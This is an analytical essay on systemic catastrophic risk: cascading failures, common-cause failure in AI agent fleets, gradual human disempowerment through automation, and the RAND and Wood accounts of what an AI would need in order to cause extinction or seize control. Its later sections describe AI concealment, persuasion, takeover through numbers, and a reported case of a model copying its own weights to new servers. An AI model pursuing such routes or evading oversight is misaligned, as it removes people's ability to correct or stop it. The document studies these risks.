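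A tightly connected system can fail catastrophically without an attack or outside shock. In Helbing's example of a crowd disaster, people stand so close together that small, accidental pushes pass from body to body and add up. Some people fall, others fall over them, and some suffocate. Better behaviour by each person would not remove the danger, because it comes from the density of the crowd.

Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, ask how several systems can fail at the same time. They identify three long-term trends that make this more likely:

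- Human economic activity has grown very large in relation to the natural resources and systems it uses.
- Links between societies have become denser and faster, and they carry more material, energy and information.
- Institutions, practices and technologies have become more alike, and firms have cut spare capacity to save money.

These trends contribute to three processes. Stress can build up slowly until a system changes abruptly, several stresses can combine within one system, and a sudden failure can spread through a tightly coupled network. Homer-Dixon and colleagues see all three in the financial crisis of 2008. Years of cheap credit had encouraged risky lending and rapid growth, which raised demand for oil. The oil price rose from $90 to nearly $150 a barrel in the first half of the year. Many Americans in new outer suburbs had weak finances and long drives to work, and more of them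 defaulted on their mortgages when petrol passed $4 a gallon. Banks around the world held securities backed by those mortgages. When banks could no longer tell which other banks were sound, they stopped doing business with one another, and world trade collapsed.

Researchers disagree about what triggered the crisis, and petrol prices are one of several hypotheses. The crisis is better evidence that problems can spread from one system to another than that they can kill a tenth of humanity. Central banks stopped the collapse by putting trillions of dollars into the economy. They could do this because governments and their institutions were still working.

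Global connection may make recovery harder as well as spreading the initial damage. Societies that broke down in the past could often draw on capital, materials and knowledge from regions the crisis had not touched. Homer-Dixon and colleagues argue that a single, tightly coupled world economy leaves fewer such regions. A worse crisis might leave no region able to help.

### Fragility without an overwhelming hazard

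Liu and colleagues use the phrase "boring apocalypses" for the slow breakdown of a fragile society. They list normal accidents among the weaknesses that can lead to it, along with failed institutions and public distrust of the authorities. Some weaknesses come from human nature, where people live, neglect or mistaken policies, and people create others on purpose.

Removing one hazard can make society more vulnerable to another. Liu and colleagues give the example of surveillance with advanced AI, which might catch someone engineering a pandemic but might also reveal where a country hides its nuclear forces. That would weaken deterrence, as would the easily tracked submarines in Bostrom's example. A government that assessed the system only as a defence against pandemics would miss this risk.

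Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, goes further and suggests that growing fragility may be inevitable. He argues that a certain type of complexity makes society fragile, which he presents as a possible case of Bostrom's vulnerable world. Useful inventions, the white balls in Bostrom's urn, could together produce a society that cannot survive a large shock, even if none of them is destructive in itself, as an easily made nuclear bomb would be. One reason is that people who adopt newer methods lose the equipment and knowledge for older ones, so they cannot easily go back.

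*Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a strong version of the claim: if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will rise until a shock large enough for complete collapse is almost certain. Whether that follows depends on how the yearly risk changes. A constant risk of 0.1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of collapse over 1,000 years, and the chance approaches 100 per cent after that. But if better safeguards halved that yearly risk every century, the total chance of collapse would never exceed about 18 per cent, however long civilisation lasted. Supporting the strong version therefore requires a reason why safeguards would not keep improving, as well as evidence that society is becoming more complex.

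Arnscheidt and colleagues combine these ideas in a framework with four parts: hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk. When a hazard meets a vulnerability, the global system may amplify the damage far beyond the direct impact. Latent risk lies dormant until conditions change. For example, governments might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or an economic collapse then left society unable to keep spraying, the planet would warm very quickly.

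### Which conditions are necessary

These accounts set out to explain different outcomes, so a condition that is necessary in one need not be necessary in another.

| Account | What must be present | What raises the likelihood or the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | For a normal accident: interactive complexity and tight coupling | Dangerous materials, and many people nearby |
| Helbing | For a systemic failure: parts that can make one another fail | Large systems, thin reserves, dense links and rapid innovation |
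| Homer-Dixon and colleagues | For a crisis: a sudden event that seriously harms many people in a short time | Economic scale, connectivity and lost diversity |
| Liu and colleagues | For existential risk: some hazard, vulnerability and exposure, but no overwhelming hazard | Weak institutions and distrust of authorities |
| Manheim | For near-certain collapse: continued technological development that keeps making society more fragile | Loss of older methods and equipment |
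| Arnscheidt and colleagues | For a global catastrophe: a hazard that meets a vulnerability | Interconnection, lost diversity, reliance on advanced technology, and latent risk |

The conditions that Homer-Dixon and colleagues call necessary define a crisis but do little to explain its causes. They explain the causes with a scheme like Mackie's, in which several sets of stresses could each lead to the same breakdown.

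None of these accounts shows that every global catastrophe requires tight coupling or a shared supplier. Bostrom's example of a nuclear test that ignites the atmosphere requires neither. It is much easier to defend the narrower claim that the failure of something people rely on can cause a global catastrophe only if a great many people rely on it, or on things that fail with it, and have no substitute in time. Connectivity, large scale and lost diversity make such a catastrophe more likely, but they are not necessary for it.

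### Common-cause failure

When something that many systems share fails, they can all stop at once without any failure passing between them. This is called a common-cause failure.

Suppose ten firms each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20. If all ten fail whenever one shared supplier fails, and only then, the chance is 0.01. The expected number of failures is 0.1 a year in both cases, so an assessor could not distinguish them using a record of average losses.

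If the firms are independent, at least one fails in 9.6 per cent of years. If they share a supplier, failures occur in only 1 per cent of years, but every firm fails in those years. A long period without failures is therefore poor evidence that a shared system is safe.

Most real cases fall between these extremes. Let N be the number of firms, p the chance that each one fails, and r the correlation between any two failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the firms always fail together. The variance of the share of firms that fail, a measure of how widely that share swings from year to year, is:

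p(1 − p)[r + (1 − r)/N]

Adding firms shrinks only the second term in the square brackets. As N grows, that term approaches zero and the variance approaches r·p(1 − p). Adding more firms cannot reduce the variance below this value unless it also lowers r.

With p at 0.01 and r at 0.2, increasing the number of firms from ten to 1,000 reduces the standard deviation of the failed share (the square root of the variance) only from 5.3 to 4.5 percentage points. If the failures were independent, it would fall from 3.1 to 0.3 points. Having a thousand firms may therefore offer much less protection against many failing at once if they all rent computers from the same provider.

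Groups with the same average correlation can have very different chances of total failure. For example, two groups of ten firms could both have p = 0.01 and r = 0.2. In the first group, there is a 0.2 per cent chance that a shared fault stops every firm, and the firms otherwise fail independently. In the second, a bad year occurs about once every 21 years and gives each firm a separate 21 per cent chance of failing, while no firm fails in other years. The chance that all ten fail together is about two in a thousand in the first group and about seven in a billion in the second. An assessor of catastrophic risk therefore has to know what the shared cause would do.

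### AI agents built on one model

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, find a similar minimum condition for AI agents that perform tasks such as moving money or changing code. Many companies may build their agents on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that developers adapt for particular uses. A bad update to that model, or a way of tricking it, could then affect all of those agents at once.

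In their model, the harm that agent k does in one episode of work is:

a_k·M·B + ξ_k

B equals 1 if the shared model suffers a common fault and 0 otherwise, M is the size of the resulting harm, and a_k measures how strongly the fault affects agent k. The last term, ξ_k, is harm from the agent's own unrelated errors. In a very large fleet, the harm from unrelated errors averages out to a predictable amount, μ, but the harm from a common fault does not, because the fault affects the agents at the same time.

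Nagaraj and Lee measure the danger by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, instead of by variance. Let s be the probability of a common fault and t the fraction of cases to count as the worst. If s is no larger than t, and a_k averages 1 across the fleet, expected shortfall per agent approaches this floor as the fleet grows:

M·s/t + μ

Their example sets M at 1, s at 3 per cent, t at 5 per cent and μ at 0.15. The common fault then occurs in three-fifths of the worst cases and adds an average of 0.6 to the loss, which makes the floor 0.75. The average loss over all cases is 0.18. In simulations with up to 2,048 agents, the worst-case loss settled at 0.752. Without a common fault, it fell towards the ordinary average as the number of agents grew.

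The result assumes that the common fault has a fixed probability, that its average effect on the agents does not shrink as the fleet grows, and that the agents' other errors are independent of one another and of the fault. Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real systems. The theorem holds for any size of M, so it would apply equally to a fault that made every agent a minute late. It explains why a shared harm persists as the fleet grows, but whether that harm could be catastrophic depends on what the agents control.

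Using different foundation models does not always remove the floor. In a second version of the model, the agents share no foundation model but respond to one another's behaviour. Each agent passes on 10 per cent of its peers' average harm in calm conditions and 60 per cent under stress. The average loss over all cases is 0.173, but the loss in the worst 5 per cent approaches 0.292. This version assumes that AI agents follow one another more closely under stress, which no experiment has yet tested.

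Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the floor for irreversible harm, so developers would have to take away the agents' ability to cause it or reduce how many of them share the same exposure. This follows largely from their assumption that reviewers always act too late to stop an irreversible action. In their analysis of a single agent, they acknowledge that a reviewer who could block some of these actions would partly make up for missing prevention. For example, a bank that holds large payments for an hour before releasing them gives a reviewer time to block them.

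A shared model also gives attackers more leverage. If one trick works on every agent, the attacker gains more as the number of agents grows, while finding the trick takes the same effort. As with an attack on a power grid, a few people could do great harm only because many others rely on the same system.

### How connection protects people

Connections between systems also carry aid, spare capacity and repairs. If ten regions each need 100 units of food and normally grow 110, a drought that halves one region's harvest leaves it 45 units short, while the other nine have 90 units to spare between them. Trade can cover the shortfall, and without it the region would starve. But if every region loses 15 per cent of its harvest at once, each is 6.5 units short and none has a surplus to send.

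Arnscheidt and colleagues accept this trade-off and illustrate it with 100 ladders leaning against a wall. If someone ties the ladders together, each is much less likely to fall, but if they do fall, they all fall at once. Connection tends to reduce small and local disasters, but the largest ones remain possible or become more likely. Which effect is larger depends on whether the shocks are local and whether help moves faster than damage. The point at which failures start to spread through the whole network is a separate problem that depends on how the links are arranged.

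A shared supplier may also be more reliable than the systems it replaces. If the ten firms' supplier failed in only 0.1 per cent of years instead of 1 per cent, the expected number of failures would fall by nine-tenths. The chance that all ten fail together would still be one in a thousand, far above the 10^-20 for independent systems. Whether the firms should share the supplier depends on how much worse it is to lose all ten at once than to lose them one at a time. The risk is easier to accept for ten cafés than for the only ten producers of a vital medicine.

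Critics also argue that crises make societies more inventive, and that science and rapid communication now help people anticipate and respond to trouble. Homer-Dixon and colleagues agree that this can happen. They describe a race between worsening problems and people's ability to solve them, and do not claim to know the outcome.

Better design can limit the danger of connection while keeping many of its benefits. Helbing recommends limits on the size of systems, weak points that break safely, as a fuse does in an electrical circuit, and backups that work on different principles from the main system. Backups should work differently because a shared cause can stop both systems at once. If a main system and its backup each fail 1 per cent of the time, independently of each other, both fail together 0.01 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that stops both,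 they fail together about 0.11 per cent of the time, about eleven times as often.

Cutting links between systems can contain a failure, but it can also prevent help from arriving. Between 2006 and mid-2008, world food prices nearly doubled after bad weather, rising oil costs and the promotion of biofuels strained supplies. Several major producers then banned food exports to protect their own people, which raised world prices further.

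## The view that the broad replacement of human work is the danger

Some researchers worry that AI will become dangerous once it can replace people in almost every kind of work, because people would then lose the influence they have while others depend on them. This could happen even if the economy ran smoothly, whereas a food system or power grid endangers people when it fails.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its title refers to a slow and effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. This loss does not require a hostile AI system or a sudden leap in ability.

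### How people could lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues begin with why institutions serve people. People exert some control on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions cannot function without them. A firm that mistreats its workers may lose them, a government that taxes wages gains from a healthy and educated population, and a ruler needs soldiers who will follow orders. This second kind of influence works even when the people in charge are selfish, but AI could weaken it in three areas.

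In the economy, people would earn less from work as AI replaced them, so their spending would have less effect on what firms produce. Firms would also leave more decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs.

Relative disempowerment could happen without a sudden event. Suppose people direct 90 per cent of the world's capital, and AI systems direct the other 10 per cent for purposes that serve nobody. The capital that people direct grows by 5 per cent a year, and the capital that AI systems direct grows by 15 per cent. After about 48 years, people direct only 10 per cent of the total, although they are about ten times richer than at the start. Their share never falls by more than 2.3 percentage points in a single year.

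AI could come to produce most of the culture that people read, watch and discuss. Until now, a group whose beliefs stopped it from feeding itself or raising children would usually shrink, which limited how harmful a lasting culture could be. Machines that do a group's work and spread its ideas would weaken that limit.

Governments could raise money from automated companies instead of from workers, and AI could replace officials, police and soldiers. Automated police might carry out orders that human officers may refuse, such as firing on a crowd.

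Changes in one area also make it harder to correct the others. Voters can normally restrain a powerful company through taxes and regulation, but the company may use its wealth to influence politicians, and AI may shape what voters believe. Workers can strike if a government ignores the public, but a strike achieves little when machines do the work.

Each step can look reasonable to the people who take it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a series of small decisions, each of which saves time or money. In a scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), automation at first brings cheaper houses and food, so few people object. By the time people recognise the pattern, automated systems run the power grid, water treatment and food distribution, and shutting them down would cause immediate collapse.

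### Earlier versions and accumulative risk

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* described this idea in 2020, before it had its name. In its scenario, machines could sustain and expand an economy entirely without people, who would then have nothing to offer in trade. The machine economy's pollution and use of resources could harm people even if no one intended it.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues developed the argument in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They compare a company that refuses to use AI to a clothing maker that keeps its manual looms while its rivals use industrial ones. In their story of an "autonomous economy", companies first give AI simple tasks such as drafting emails, then whole departments. Business speeds up until people cannot follow it, which gives companies a reason to hand over more decisions. Eventually, people have little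 reason to learn skills, and they lose the ability to govern themselves.

More broadly, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a single AI system far more capable than people. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

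Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with an imagined world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them. Manipulation, weak digital security, mass surveillance and rights violations have also eroded trust. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, markets crash, and governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate.

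Kasirzadeh's scenario differs in two ways from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It ends with a sudden shock, which gradual disempowerment does not require. Lost work is also only one of several harms that make the world fragile in Kasirzadeh's scenario, so accumulative risk could lead to a similar collapse while most people still had jobs.

### The conditions the argument needs

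Gradual disempowerment requires four conditions. First, AI must replace people, not merely assist them. A hospital whose doctors use AI to treat twice as many patients still needs doctors, but if it can treat patients without any doctors, they gain nothing by threatening to leave. The boundary between assisting and replacing is not sharp, because a tool that lets one person do the work of ten also lets an employer dismiss nine. People's influence depends on whether the institution could carry on if they withdrew their work.

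AI would also have to replace people in several domains at once. If it replaced factory and office workers but governments still depended on human soldiers, officials and voters, people could use the political power this gave them to tax the owners of the machines. Broad replacement would remove these other sources of influence too.

Broad automation is necessary for gradual disempowerment, but narrower automation could still cause most people to lose control permanently in a different way. A ruler with an automated army and police force, for example, might hold power against almost everyone while farmers and teachers kept their jobs.

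The third condition is competitive pressure strong enough that people keep automating when they would prefer to stop. Suppose two countries each gain 3 units if both limit automation and 2 if neither does. If only one automates, it gains 4 and the other gains 1. Each country does better by automating, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both limit it. The same pressure can also affect the quality of work. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, notes that teams of people and AI might outcompete human-only teams on efficiency even if their output departed from human values.

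Finally, people must lose the means to reverse course. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* that delegation does not establish this, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways to get the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. People can lose those options by losing the necessary skills. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies that cut junior jobs also cut the supply of future experts. Once the last people able to do an automated system's work had retired, a government could still have the legal right to switch the system off but have no one to take over the work.

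### Ownership, votes and vetoes

The most detailed published criticism, the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that wages could disappear but denies that people would lose control of the economy. It argues that people would own the machines and receive the income from them. AI could invest for these owners, and governments could tax any income AI systems earned. In the numerical example above, the AI-directed capital would then serve human owners, and its growth would not disempower them.

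The essay predicts that power will instead become concentrated in a few people. Ordinary citizens could lose their influence, but the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would have the means and a strong reason to keep theirs. The essay argues that the disempowerment of everyone is plausible mainly if AI is misaligned, meaning that the AI pursues aims its developers or users do not want. If researchers solve misalignment, the essay's guess is that the disempowerment of everyone is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

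The small number of leaders also makes cooperation easier. Suppose the two countries in the earlier example face the same choice every year, can detect cheating, and would respond to it by automating from then on. Neither then benefits from cheating as long as both value next year's gains at least half as much as this year's. This reasoning fails if they cannot verify each other's actions, and the essay includes that difficulty as an objection to its own position.

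In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit argues that ownership is less secure than it looks. Property rights and taxes work only while the state enforces them, so people without wages would depend heavily on a state that no longer needed them. AI systems may also serve an institution rather than the person who nominally leads it. Kulveit compares such leaders to the British monarch, who has almost no say over how the government spends the taxes collected in his name.

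Another reader objects that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II was deposed. The British monarchy supports the claim that formal and real power can separate, but it is poor evidence that they would separate without anyone noticing or resisting.

The criticism is a strong objection to the claim that every human would lose control, but it is much less reassuring for people who own little. They may fare similarly whether a few billionaires direct the automated economy or nobody does, since in both cases they could lack any means of changing it.

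Powerful agents may also have selfish reasons to leave people with something. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, applies this reasoning to a misaligned AI much stronger than humanity. The AI has a reason to treat people better if they can move to a rival system. Even if they cannot, a patient AI would take only part of what they produce, because taking everything would reduce what it could take later. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape and that cares little about the future.

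This defence depends on people producing something the AI wants. Suppose they produce 100 units a year, and an AI could either take 40 every year or take all 100 once and end production. Taking 40 every year is better for the AI if it values each year's income at more than 60 per cent of the previous year's. But if machines could produce 150 units a year with the same land and energy, the AI would gain more by replacing the people. Thompson's argument is therefore weakest where human work has lost its value, the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

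### What oil-rich states show

Rulers of oil-rich states can raise money without taxing many workers, so their record offers a partial test of this view. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make this comparison in their "intelligence curse" argument, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises. They expect automated economies to weaken democracy and living standards, as some researchers think resource wealth does.

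The evidence from oil is mixed. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo had found no such effect on democracy in data for 1800 to 2006. Andersen and Ross reply that the effect appeared only from about 1980, after governments in developing countries took control of oil income that previously went to foreign firms.

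Rulers who need little labour do not always neglect their citizens. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Norway, which was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil, saved much of the income in a public fund.

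These cases show that how a government treats its people does not depend only on whether its income comes from their work. They are weaker evidence about broad automation, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials. Some autocracies may provide generous welfare because their rulers fear revolt, and automated security forces could reduce that fear. Norway's experience suggests that strong democratic institutions help most if they exist before the new income arrives.

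### New tasks and public resistance

Earlier waves of automation destroyed some jobs but created others, and many economists expect AI to do the same. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that earlier machines mostly made workers more productive, whereas an AI system with human-level abilities could also learn the new jobs. Their argument concerns what happens when few tasks remain that only people can do, so the amount of work AI has replaced so far does not settle it.

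New jobs would not necessarily preserve people's influence either. If an AI system can do a day's work for $5, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than $5 for the same work. People might pay extra for a human teacher or nurse, but they would need an income to do so. Most people could therefore have jobs but earn low wages and have little bargaining power.

A more serious gap in the argument is that it leaves out public resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the danger but omit feedback that would slow it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause a run that ruins it, and fear of losing work could similarly lead to protests, new parties or bans long before AI had replaced most workers.

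Jedlička shows that a smooth slide into dependence is not inevitable, but does not show that resistance would succeed. Conflict could lead to better laws, or it could give a government an excuse to automate its police. The timing of resistance also matters, because strikes and protests are strongest while employers and rulers still need people.

### Whether it is a catastrophe if nobody dies

By the benchmark of killing a tenth of humanity, gradual disempowerment is not a global catastrophe if everyone survives. It could become one if an automated economy took the land, water or energy that people need to live, as in absolute disempowerment, but losing influence over the economy does not by itself deprive people of these resources.

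If gradual disempowerment causes no mass deaths, it should be classed as a permanent loss of human control, which needs a separate test. Sienicki and Sienicki propose testing whether people have lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that well-aligned AI might govern better than people, who are often selfish and closed-minded, and that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. But a population that hands over decisions permanently loses control only if it cannot take them back. It could be just as comfortable as a population that still has that option, and it might not discover the loss until it tried to change something.

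## The view that an AI would need several rare abilities at once

People could gradually lose their influence without any AI attacking them, but an AI that set out to kill everyone would face many practical obstacles. Some researchers think it would need an unusual combination of abilities to overcome them. If they are right, an AI that lacked even one of those abilities could not cause human extinction, and governments would know which abilities to watch for.

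*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, is the most direct attempt to identify these abilities. It concerns extinction, so its requirements don't automatically apply to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

### The RAND study

The study, whose approach Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, tests the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. A single such scenario would refute it. The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician counted only the death of every human as extinction, so even the collapse of civilisation did not qualify. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and geoengineering (deliberate, large-scale interference with the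 climate).

The nuclear war scenario did not refute the hypothesis. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland. Fires in the most flammable areas would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

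The team found extinction by pathogens harder to dismiss, and could neither rule it out nor show that it was likely. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, but many people would isolate themselves. If 1 per cent of the world's population avoided infection, about 82 million people would survive.

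Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and remain in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable, whereas people could survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary to the poles. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study at length, reports that the team called this a "true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis. They also found it unclear how AI would help cause it. The result is good evidence that people could be wiped out despite being numerous and scattered, but weaker evidence that AI would be decisive.

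Three scenarios cannot cover every possible route to extinction, and the word "conclusively" means that a counterexample must meet a high standard. The dangers could also combine. The RAND team note that one attack could kill people who had survived another, and that a small remaining population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

### The four requirements

From these scenarios, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon derive four things an AI would need to cause extinction:

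- an objective to cause extinction
- control over the key physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to continue without human support after society begins to collapse.

Vermeer says that an AI that lacked any of the four abilities would fail. He also thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

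The three scenarios require the objective because each involves a long series of difficult steps that nobody would complete by accident. But the objective need not be the AI's own. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts, in which people either use AI as a weapon or lose control of it. On the first path, a person could supply the objective.

Extinction could also be a side effect of another goal. In the machine economy that *ARCHES* describes, pollution and resource use could make the planet unlivable even if no person or machine had that aim. This route is not one of the three that RAND examined, so the objective of causing extinction is not necessary for extinction in general. It is not necessary for a lesser catastrophe either. For example, if a government gave an AI system a role in decisions about nuclear weapons, a false warning from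 that system could start an unintended war.

An AI cannot kill people without some effect on the material world, but it does not need to control physical systems itself if people can do the physical work. For the pathogen scenario, the RAND study treats either human assistance or generally capable robots as sufficient for that work. In a lesser catastrophe, the AI might only advise someone who already had a laboratory and the skill to use it.

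Commercial adoption of robots could make direct control easier to obtain. In a paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update could turn millions of robots into bodies for AI-enabled adversaries. An AI could then use robots that customers had already bought and would not need to build its own.

How much an AI needs persuasion and concealment depends on how long its actions take and how much human help they require. Producing enough greenhouse gas to make the Earth uninhabitable would be a huge industrial project, and inspectors could stop it if they noticed. An attack that finished within minutes would leave people little time to respond, even if it were obvious. An AI might not need to persuade anyone if a government had already given it control of weapons. Persuasion and concealment are therefore necessary for some routes to extinction or a lesser catastrophe, but not for all.

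The ability to keep operating without people matters mainly for extinction. An AI that killed a tenth of humanity and then lost its electricity supply would still have caused a global catastrophe. Even for extinction, the requirement is doubtful in the geoengineering scenario, since long-lived gases would go on heating the planet after the AI stopped working. The Sociable lists three minimum capabilities for that scenario, and survival without people is not among them.

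An AI would also have a selfish reason to keep people alive while it depended on them. AI Impacts, a research organisation, points out that an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself, because people run the power plants. This might restrain an AI that valued its own survival, but not a person who wanted to destroy humanity and did not care what happened to the AI afterwards.

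### Wood's minimum conditions

*What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (Wood, 2023) lists conditions meant to cover any global catastrophe, not just extinction. Wood wanted to stop critics from dismissing the danger by attacking assumptions it does not depend on, such as conscious machines or a sudden leap in ability. He says "software" instead of "AI" because nobody doubts that software exists and can cause harm. One of his examples is Stuxnet, a computer worm that made centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme speed up and destroy themselves.

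Wood's five conditions overlap with only some of RAND's requirements.

| Wood's condition | Closest RAND requirement |
|---|---|
| The software can influence the real world, directly or indirectly | Control over physical systems, or persuasion |
| It has direct or indirect access to physical mechanisms that can seriously harm people | Control over physical systems |
| It operates in ways that people might fail to understand or anticipate | None |
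| It can anticipate what people might do and take countermeasures | Persuasion and concealment |
| It can act quickly or stealthily enough to avoid being stopped in time | Concealment |

Wood does not require an AI to have the objective of causing extinction or to be able to keep operating without people. He also accepts speed in place of stealth, which RAND's list does not.

Not all five conditions are necessary. Nikos Helios, commenting on Wood's article, doubts that an AI would have to anticipate people's actions, since it could overwhelm people by launching fifty plans at once. If each plan had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64 per cent, though a flaw shared by all the plans would lower it. Faulty warning software could also start a nuclear war without anticipating anything. The third condition is not necessary for deliberate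 misuse, because an attacker could do enormous damage with a program that its makers understood perfectly.

The conditions are not sufficient for a global catastrophe either, because none of them concerns scale. Software that controlled a single chemical plant could meet all five and kill thousands of people in one city. The harm would become global only if the software also reached many such plants or the harm spread in some other way. Wood's list is most useful as a description of how people might fail to stop a dangerous program.

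### Whether loss of control would come first

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with threats to humanity's survival, criticises RAND for starting with extinction rather than with how an AI might take control. It argues that an AI would not have to kill everyone in a single campaign. The AI could take control first, which requires far fewer deaths, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

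The Observatory's main example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. The deaths amounted to roughly 0.01 per cent of the population, which would be about a million people worldwide today. An AI might need even less force if it could manipulate what people believed or pay them to carry out tasks. The Observatory also objects that RAND gives no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and the climate.

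The German occupation of the Netherlands shows that conquerors don't need to kill most of a population, but they do need a way to hold power. Germany had an army that could occupy the country, and it relied on Dutch officials and workers to keep the country running. The occupation ended after five years. An AI that took control would need its own means of enforcement, and it could kill everyone only if people were unable to regain control first.

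A commenter on the article says that the Observatory moves the goalposts, because RAND deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone, and asks for a concrete strategy an AI could use. The Observatory replies that an AI with power over a population could order some people to kill others or to build weapons for a false reason, and would not need to hurry. The Observatory thus explains what an AI could do after taking control, but says much less about how it would take control.

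The strongest part of the reply is that an AI might not need to meet all four of RAND's requirements when it began its attack, which would make them less demanding than they seem. If it already had control, it could meet the others later. For instance, it could order factories to make robots and wait until it no longer needed human workers. It would also have less need for secrecy if nobody could remove it from power. It would still need the objective of human extinction to cause it deliberately, but it could rule permanently without wanting to kill anyone.

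An AI might take control without being far more intelligent than people. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and have more resources, which would give them an advantage if they worked together. Once developers have trained a system, they can run many copies of it, so numbers could make up for the lack of exceptional ability in any one copy. The copies would still need to coordinate against people and have some way to turn their numbers into physical power.

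RAND researchers treat loss of control as a danger in its own right. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Such an incident could be brief and local, and it would give an AI the unlimited time that the Observatory describes only if it became global and irreversible.

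The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged that AI agents could not yet operate alone for as long as a loss of control would probably require. Agents lost track of long tasks and often failed to adapt to unexpected obstacles. They also could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers, such as passing cloud providers' identity checks. In at least one laboratory study, though, a model had copied files it treated as its own code and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) to new servers. Agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so the report's judgement is a poor guide to what they can do now.

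The disagreement affects which safeguards governments should prioritize. Vermeer opposes halting AI development and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on powerful greenhouse gases, better pandemic surveillance and research on AI safety. The first three would make extinction harder to cause, whoever attempted it. But an AI that already controlled governments could reverse them, so if humans lose control first, the most important safeguards are those that prevent that loss.

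### How far AI is from running without people

An AI agent can become independent of its owner long before it becomes independent of humanity. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines the prospect of agents that earn enough to pay for their own operation. Most agents still rely on computing power that a human operator provides. An agent that rented its own servers would escape that dependence, but people would still have to maintain the servers, generate the electricity and make replacement chips.

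Physical independence is much harder to achieve. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely, along with the machines it runs on and the industries that support them, if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to maintain the power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips and build data centres. They would also have to repair and replace one another.

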